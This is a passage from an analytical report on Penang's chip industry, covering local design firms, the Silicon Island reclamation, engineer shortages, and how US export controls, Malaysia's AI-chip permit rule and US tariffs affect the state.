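The agency also counts more than 9,500 high-value jobs in semiconductor design and development since the launch. Spread over 50 companies, that would be 190 new jobs each. For comparison, the two design parks in Selangor, the state around Kuala Lumpur, house 407 engineers in 20 companies, or about 20 each, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia unveils homegrown chips worth RM300m* (2026). The Penang figure makes more sense if it includes development staff at large multinationals, or jobs that investors have promised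 but not yet filled, so it should not be read as the number of new chip designers.

Foreign companies are a large part of the growth. Microsoft, AMD, Taiwan's Alchip, the American power-chip company Monolithic Power Systems and the electronics manufacturer Celestica agreed to open design or research operations in Penang's design park. The park will have about a million square feet of offices and laboratories, half of it in a second phase that MIDA says will cost RM308 million and is due by 2027. These employers bring work that Penang's own companies could not yet win, but their designs will belong to head offices abroad.

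### Local chips and the case of Oppstar

On 16 October 2026 the federal government presented six products from companies in Malaysia. Three came from companies that the Penang programme supports:

- SkyeChip's MARS1000 is an AI processor for cameras, robots and factory machines.
- SiliconX's chip is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose circuits a customer can rearrange after manufacture.
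- Infinecs' Maxwell regulates power in vehicles.

The government estimated that all six could together generate RM300 million in sales. That forecast is less than a thousandth of the E&E exports Penang reported for the first half of 2026. Akmal said the companies still had to win customers and pass the industry's qualification tests, a point also made in *Malaysia unveils six locally designed chips* (Hsiao, 2026). Qualification can be slow, particularly for cars, because manufacturers want proof that a part will survive years of heat and vibration.

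One of the six "homegrown" products, MaiStorage's aiDAPTIV+, belongs to a product line of its Taiwanese affiliate, Phison. InvestPenang had already announced another, the SiliconX chip, in November 2025. The event's organisers credited the products to companies in Selangor's design parks, while InvestPenang credits SkyeChip's and SiliconX's technology to engineers in Penang. Companies can have offices in both states, so adding the two states' totals would probably count some companies twice.

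SkyeChip's other work is more closely related to AI accelerators. InvestPenang says that Penang engineers at companies including SkyeChip have developed technology for HBM3E, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory, and for networks that carry data between parts of a chip. Companies can license such circuits to accelerator designers, so a Penang company could earn money from an AI processor without designing the whole processor or finding a buyer for it.

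Oppstar Technology, a local company, has built a business selling chip design as a service. It does part or all of the work of turning a customer's specification into a layout for the fab. SEMI lists it with SkyeChip and the test specialist Experior among young Penang companies serving multinationals around the world. Its customers have also included China's Xiamen KirinCore. When Oppstar listed on the Malaysian stock exchange in March 2023, it raised about RM104 million and had annual sales of a little over RM50 million.

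That made Oppstar a success by local standards, but its sales would have to grow about twentyfold to reach the lower limit of the national target for design companies. Such growth is difficult because the customer normally owns the finished design, so Oppstar earns a fee for the work and usually nothing more, however many chips are sold. It needs roughly twice as many engineers to double its service income, whereas a company that licenses its own circuits can sell the same work again.

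Service work trains engineers and brings in cash, and Oppstar may use both to build its own designs. In February 2026 it joined the state programme as a partner, which lets smaller companies draw on its engineers. But its record so far is better evidence that Penang can do advanced design work than that Penang can own the resulting designs.

Galatek, an equipment maker that had just opened a Penang hub, raised a similar problem in June 2026. It pointed to deep technology and intellectual property as hurdles for the state, according to Shu (2026), in *Penang moves up value chain; Galatek flags deep-tech, IP hurdles*. "Deep technology" usually means products that depend on years of scientific or engineering research. Investors in companies that develop these products may wait a long time for any income, and customers hesitate to use an unproven supplier's part in an important product.

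### Silicon Island

Penang is also building Silicon Island, which will add about 930 hectares of land for the industry off the south coast of Penang Island. The factories around Bayan Lepas have little room left to expand, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia builds a new ‘Silicon Island’ to house its AI ambitions* (2026). Chow has said the island will make room for advanced packaging, research and AI.

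The state originally planned three islands, A, B and C, and meant to use land sales to help pay for new transport links. In 2023 it cut the project to Island A, roughly half the original area, after the federal government asked for a smaller scheme. But the Penang writer and activist Netto (2026) pointed out in *Draft Penang Structure Plan 2040* that Islands B and C still appear on the draft plan's map. This gives opponents a good reason to doubt that the reduction is permanent, though it doesn't prove that the state will build the other two islands.

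The main industrial area, the Green Tech Park, will cover 283 hectares, or about 30 per cent of the island. Much of the rest is for offices, hotels, apartments and roads.

Reclamation began in September 2023. Chow expected to reclaim 300 to 400 acres a year from 2024, according to Buletin Mutiara's *Historic visit to Silicon Island*. The lower rate would have produced about 840 acres by October 2026, but the actual total was 500 acres (202.3 hectares), according to 蕃新聞's *檳城矽島填海202公頃，工業用地交付日仍未定* (2026). Chow had said the pace could follow demand, so some of the shortfall may be deliberate.

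Progress has become steadier. The Star's *Penang unveils Green Tech Park of Silicon Island's visionary smart city* (2025) put the total reclaimed area at 101.2 hectares in October 2025, so the contractors doubled it in a year. At that rate they would finish reclamation in about 2033. The first section of the bridge to the island should open in December 2028 and the whole link in June 2029. As of October 2026, the developers had not published a handover date for industrial land, a price or the name of any tenant.

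The official forecasts are much higher than this. The island is forecast to add RM1.1 trillion to economic output by 2050 and create about 220,000 jobs, according to Penang Property Talk's *Penang’s Silicon Island set to contribute RM1.1 trillion to GDP by 2050* (2026). Over 25 years, that averages RM44 billion a year, more than a third of the state's current annual output. The forecast also implies one new job for every eight people now living in Penang. Both figures depend on companies that have not yet announced plans to come.

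Fishermen have opposed the project since long before dredging began, because the site covers inshore waters where they catch fish and prawns. Environmental groups object to the loss of seabed habitat and to the mud that dredging stirs up. In 2021 an appeal board cancelled the first environmental approval in a case brought by fishermen, and the developers had to submit a new assessment.

The state has responded by compensating fishermen and working to restore the marine environment. Penang Infrastructure Corporation, the state company in charge, says it has spent more than RM30 million on payments, boats, engines and better landing facilities. By August 2025, 118 of the 295 active fishermen who owned boats had received new boats and engines, according to Gamuda's *Penang Infrastructure Corporation CEO says 80 hectares of Silicon Island reclaimed*. The corporation is also building artificial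 reefs, releasing young fish and prawns, and planning to plant 200,000 mangrove trees by 2030.

New boats and engines help fishermen travel further, but longer trips use more fuel and do not replace a fishing ground close to shore. Whether the reefs and releases make up for the loss depends on future catches, which the state should publish alongside its spending. The wider dispute is also growing, and the civil rights group Aliran has published a call to remove another reclamation site, at the Middle Bank seagrass bed, from the draft Structure Plan (Aliran's *Penang's marine sanctuary plan undermined by structure plan’s reclamation clause* (2026)).

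Silicon Island would be more useful for packaging than for design, because a packaging plant needs a large site, power, water and a road for trucks. Chip designers need an office, fast computers and access to a laboratory, all of which the design park can provide on existing land. Delays on the island would therefore do little harm to the design plan, which depends mainly on people.

### Finding enough engineers

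Penang's main training body is the Penang Skills Development Centre (PSDC), founded in 1989. The state, industry and universities set it up, but companies lead it. Member companies help govern the centre, tell it which skills they lack, and lend or donate equipment. Their engineers help design the courses and sometimes teach them. Competing employers can share the cost of a machine or course that none of them would fully use alone. Sharing the cost also reduces a common problem with training, in which one company pays and a rival hires the graduate.

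The chip-design academy applies this model to new subjects. It teaches physical design, verification, custom layout and analogue design in courses of four to nine weeks, according to InvestPenang's *Penang Unveils Chip Design Academy to Accelerate ‘Made-by-Malaysia’ AI Chips* (2025). The first 25 trainees began in June 2025 (Malay Mail, 2025). By February 2026 the academy had trained more than 400 people, close to its first target of 500 in two years. InvestPenang says 96 per cent of those who completed its programme for new graduates now work in chip design.

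That is a good result, but the 400 include engineers who already had jobs and people who took Arm's courses, so Penang did not gain 400 new designers. The different workforce figures are easy to confuse:

| Figure | Area | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 engineers | Malaysia | Government target for training and upskilling |
| 10,000 people | Malaysia | Target for Arm courses over four years |
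| 1,000 engineers | Penang | Chip-design academy's training target |
| More than 400 people | Penang | Count of people trained by February 2026 |
| About 850 engineers | Malaysia | Count of people trained by the Advanced Semiconductor Academy of Malaysia |
| Shortages in the tens of thousands | Malaysia | Employers' estimates |

None of these is a count of unfilled design jobs in Penang. The 60,000 target includes existing engineers who need new skills, though news reports often treat it as the size of the shortage. Employers' estimates give some indication of hiring plans, but companies also benefit from a large supply of graduates, which helps keep pay down. A survey of vacancies by occupation and years of experience would be more useful.

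Experienced designers are probably scarcer than graduates. A short course can prepare an engineer to check one part of a chip, but leading a design takes someone who has seen several chips through to production, and each may take a year or more. Most such people in Penang work for multinationals. The new Microsoft and AMD operations will train more of them, but in the meantime will compete with SkyeChip and Oppstar for senior staff.

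Singapore competes for them too. A new engineering graduate there typically starts on about S$4,500 a month, or roughly RM14,000, while one in Penang often starts on RM5,000 or less. Higher rents in Singapore offset part of the difference, but a Malaysian who saves there and spends at home keeps most of it. The World Bank estimated in 2011 that about a million people from Malaysia lived abroad, over half of them in Singapore, and that about a third of the million had degrees. That estimate is old and covers every profession, so it can't show how many chip designers leave Penang each year.

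Higher pay is the obvious remedy, but local start-ups, the companies the state most wants to help, are the least able to afford it. A multinational can raise salaries in Penang and still pay less than it would in California. A start-up has to fund salaries before its first chip has a customer. The state's grant of at most RM2 million a year would pay about 16 engineers RM10,000 a month each, with little left for software or prototypes.

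## How do US export controls and tariffs affect Penang?

US export controls do not affect most of Penang's current work, because its factories mainly handle ordinary processors, memory and older chips rather than the AI chips that Washington wants to keep from China. The controls matter more for the work Penang hopes to win, packaging AI accelerators and designing its own advanced chips. Since 19 November 2026, a new US rule has made it harder for Malaysian companies to have advanced chips made. The US duty on advanced chips has had little effect on the state, but a broader duty could be costly.

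### Chips coming in and chips going out

US officials worry mainly about diversion, the transfer of controlled chips to buyers or countries barred from receiving them. These chips are mostly finished accelerators, often already inside servers, that enter Malaysia for data centres. Many of those data centres are in Johor, at the other end of the peninsula from Penang. According to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026), Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and projects that depend on Chinese demand are most at risk. Penang, by contrast, mainly imports dies and exports packaged chips.

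The best-known cases fit this pattern. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about who would use the equipment, and a minister said the servers had gone on to Malaysia. On 23 November 2026 the US government added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to its Entity List, a register of foreign companies that need a licence to receive US technology. It was concerned about the diversion of advanced chips through South-East Asia, according to 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026). These cases do not show whether anyone has diverted chips through Penang, which also has factories that could assemble servers.

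Chips are probably less likely to go missing at a packaging plant than in a data-centre supply chain, because the plant's customer knows how many good dies it sent and expects that many packages back, less the failures, while a server may pass through several resellers before anyone switches it on.

### Malaysia's permit rule

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced that high-performance AI chips of US origin would need a permit to leave the country. The requirement took effect immediately and covered exports, transhipment and goods in transit, but not imports.

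MITI's announcement was broader than the law it relied on, section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010. Section 12 is a "catch-all" provision for goods that are not on Malaysia's list of controlled items. It requires exporters to notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead if they know or reasonably suspect that someone will use the goods for a restricted activity. The Act defines restricted activities in terms of weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems.

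A Penang company might export accelerators to a commercial cloud provider with no reason to suspect a link to weapons. Under MITI's announcement, the company needs a permit, but under section 12 alone it seems to have nothing to report. A cautious exporter would apply anyway. If one didn't, a prosecutor would have to prove what the company knew or should have suspected, which is much harder than proving that it exported a chip without a permit.

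Adding the chips to the controlled list would close this gap, because a listed item needs a permit regardless of what the exporter suspects. MITI said in July 2025 that it was still considering this, so exporters have to check the current list before shipping. "US origin" also needs a clearer definition for Penang, because an accelerator designed in California, made in Taiwan and packaged in Bayan Lepas could count as American, Taiwanese or Malaysian, depending on the test used.

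### What the November 2026 rule changed

US export controls can apply to a chip that never enters the United States. Advanced fabs everywhere depend on American software and machines, and the foreign direct product rule extends the controls to advanced chips made with them. A shipment of dies from Taiwan to Penang may therefore need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the controls.

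The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the November 2026 rule because Chinese companies could rent time in other countries on chips they could not freely buy. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

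The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

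In Penang, the exemption favours Intel. Because Intel is American, its local subsidiary should be able to bring accelerator dies to Project Pelican, its advanced packaging complex, without a country licence. ASE is Taiwanese and Inari is Malaysian, so neither has that advantage. They may still be able to receive dies another way, because BIS kept a licence exception for advanced-compute manufacturing, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

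An older BIS rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company whose ultimate parent is in China, wherever the plant is. Tongfu's majority stake probably brings TF-AMD under this rule, so AMD would need a licence to send it Instinct accelerators. Ordinary PC and server processors below the performance limits do not raise this problem.

The data-centre control applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS sets the limit at 12 million total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of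 about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H200s. Data centres that already provide more than this to such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

This control has little direct effect on packaging plants, but Penang could still suffer if Malaysia enforced the rules badly in Johor. BIS says it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter licensing or a lower status in the US control system. Import restrictions would affect exporters, and Penang supplies more than half of Malaysia's electrical and electronics exports.

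### Why small chips can count as AI chips

The most important change for Penang's designers is a presumption that the US Bureau of Industry and Security introduced in January 2025. Some months earlier, analysts had found dies made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor, although TSMC could not legally supply Huawei. In response, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required fabs and packagers to presume that a logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a more advanced one, was a controlled data-centre chip. Many phone processors and camera chips use such processes, so the presumption covers far more than AI accelerators.

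Fabs and packagers had three ways to overcome it, as WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) sets out:

- BIS has approved the chip's designer, or the designer qualifies as "authorised".
- The fab packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, and verifies the number of transistors.
- An OSAT company that BIS has approved packages the chip and verifies the number of transistors.

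The limit is normally 30 billion transistors. Nvidia's H100 accelerator has 80 billion, so a transistor count can quickly show that a small chip is not a large accelerator. The count mainly helped small design firms that BIS had not approved.

Designers based in Malaysia can no longer use either option that relies on a transistor count. The rule's summary describes only a reduction in options for designers in countries where advanced chips need a licence. 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that both options are closed to designers located in the five countries, or with an ultimate parent there. The same now applies to designers from China, Russia and other countries of concern. According to 이, BIS wants to stop Chinese-backed companies from using South-East Asian subsidiaries to order AI chips from fabs in Taiwan and South Korea.

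The restriction depends on who designed the chip, not on where a factory packages it. Approved packagers in Penang can still use a transistor count to clear a chip from a small designer in Taiwan or Germany, but not one from a Penang start-up.

### Three chips packaged in Penang

Suppose a large US cloud company designs an accelerator, TSMC makes the dies and Intel packages them at Pelican. BIS has approved most of the big American designers, so TSMC can rely on the designer's own classification of the chip, though the accelerator will still be classified as a controlled product. The shipment to Penang is exempt from the country licence because the Intel unit there has an American parent, and Intel can send the finished packages to the United States without a US export licence. The main new burden is reporting. MITI's announcement would also require a Malaysian permit when the packages leave.

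If the finished accelerators went to Johor instead, an American cloud company could use the exemption, while a Malaysian data-centre operator would need a licence.

Suppose a Malaysian start-up in Penang's design programme develops a camera chip with 5 billion transistors, to be made in Taiwan on a 7-nanometre process. Before 19 November, an approved OSAT company could package the chip, confirm that it had far fewer than 30 billion transistors and ship it without a licence. That count no longer exempts the chip. The law presumes that it is a data-centre AI chip, and sending such chips to Malaysia now requires a licence. Unless the start-up gets approved or authorised status, its fab must apply for a licence.

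Approval may be difficult for a young company. A US government committee considers an applicant's compliance record, its ability to prevent misuse and its relationships with US and foreign companies, according to the law firm WSGR. A start-up with ten employees and no product on sale has little evidence to offer on any of these. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) set 31 December 2026 as the last day for applications, after which applicants may count as authorised for 180 days. That gave Malaysian designers only six weeks to apply after the new rule took effect. BIS expected the extension to produce only about 20 more approved designers.

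The start-up could also choose an older process. SilTerra, the Malaysian fab that helps with shared prototype wafers, uses processes much older than 16 nanometres, and the presumption does not apply to them. An older process works for a power regulator like Infinecs' Maxwell, but a camera chip would need a larger die and use more power, making it harder to sell.

A Chinese-owned designer faces the same presumption with less chance of overcoming it. For example, a designer with engineers in Penang and a parent in Shenzhen could not use a transistor count to overcome the presumption, even for a chip with 5 billion transistors. Its location and its parent would each rule that out, so moving the engineers to Europe would not help. The fab can apply for a licence, and refusal is not automatic. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced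 Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of the H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips. But a fab with plenty of other customers has little reason to wait for a licence decision.

The effect on Penang's packaging lines should be small for now, because Malaysian designers order few advanced chips. The effect on the state's design plans is more serious, because its programme subsidises software, prototypes and training but cannot grant the US approval that an advanced design now needs. Foreign companies' design centres are better protected if BIS has approved the parent company, which gives multinationals another advantage over local firms. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to ask BIS to change the rule, and a sensible request would be a transistor-count option for small Malaysian designers whose owners are known.

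### How Penang's firms and Anwar responded

CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported Malaysia's first response on 18 November. A day later, The Star's *Penang SMEs wary of impact from tighter US chip export curbs* (2026) reported fears among Penang's small and medium-sized firms that the rule could stall projects and delay orders. Few of these firms handle AI chips themselves, but a toolmaker or test equipment supplier loses work if its customer postpones a production line while waiting for a licence.

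On 1 December the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament that the United States had made it a condition of American companies' investments that chips they produced in Malaysia "cannot be exported to other countries except the US". He said Malaysia was prepared to accept this but not a similar limit on companies from China or elsewhere, which must be free to make chips in Malaysia for their own markets (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). He had discussed this with President Trump in Manila.

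Anwar's statement is the only evidence for the condition. He said it was subject to "existing agreements" but did not name one, and the summary of the November rule contains nothing like it. Taken literally, the condition would seriously harm Penang, because Intel and Micron could no longer send processors and drives from the state to computer makers in Asia or buyers in Europe. Anwar more likely meant advanced AI chips, since he was answering a question about the new controls, but he did not say so, and companies planning a packaging line in Penang need the condition in writing.

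His promise to Chinese companies also has limits. Malaysia can welcome a Chinese-owned designer, but it cannot make a Taiwanese fab ignore US law.

On 6 December Anwar told the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, and the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, to meet chip makers and assess the effect of US chip restrictions on the semiconductor industry. He warned that tens of thousands of jobs could be affected, a figure that covers all of Malaysia, not just Penang (The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026)). He called the matter quite worrying but under control for the time being (Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026)).

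### Tariffs

A tariff can hit a packaging centre unusually hard because the duty can apply to a chip's full value, not just the value added there. US customs has generally treated the country where a factory assembles a chip as its country of origin, so a processor packaged in Penang usually counts as Malaysian even if its die came from Taiwan. If the processor is worth $200 and Penang's work accounts for $20 of that, a 10 per cent duty would be $20, as much as Penang added. The successor to tariff item 807, which encouraged American companies to assemble chips abroad in the 1960s, can still let an importer deduct the value of American components, so Intel could benefit if the die was made in Arizona but not if it was made in Taiwan.

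In January 2026 the United States imposed a 25 per cent duty on a narrow group of advanced chips, including the H200. The duty uses the same performance thresholds as that month's change in China licensing, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chips for data centres in the United States are exempt, so the duty falls mainly on chips that pass through the country to buyers elsewhere, particularly in China. No company has confirmed that it packages these chips in Penang, and even if Intel starts to do so, those bound for American data centres should enter duty-free.

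The 10 per cent duty of July 2026 could apply to more of Penang's output, depending on which products are exempt. The US exempted most semiconductors, computers and solid-state drives from the general tariffs it announced in April 2025. If the July duty has the same exemptions, Penang's processors and drives are exempt, but machines from companies such as ViTrox and Pentamaster may not be. Exporters have to check each product's customs code against the list of exemptions.

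A wider duty on semiconductors is the larger threat. When the US government introduced the January duty, it said it might extend tariffs to many more chips and give credits to companies that invest in American production. Intel and Micron are building fabs in the United States and could use such credits to offset duty on what they ship from Penang. Inari and other Malaysian-owned packagers have no comparable American investments, so their customers would have to pay the duty or move the work.
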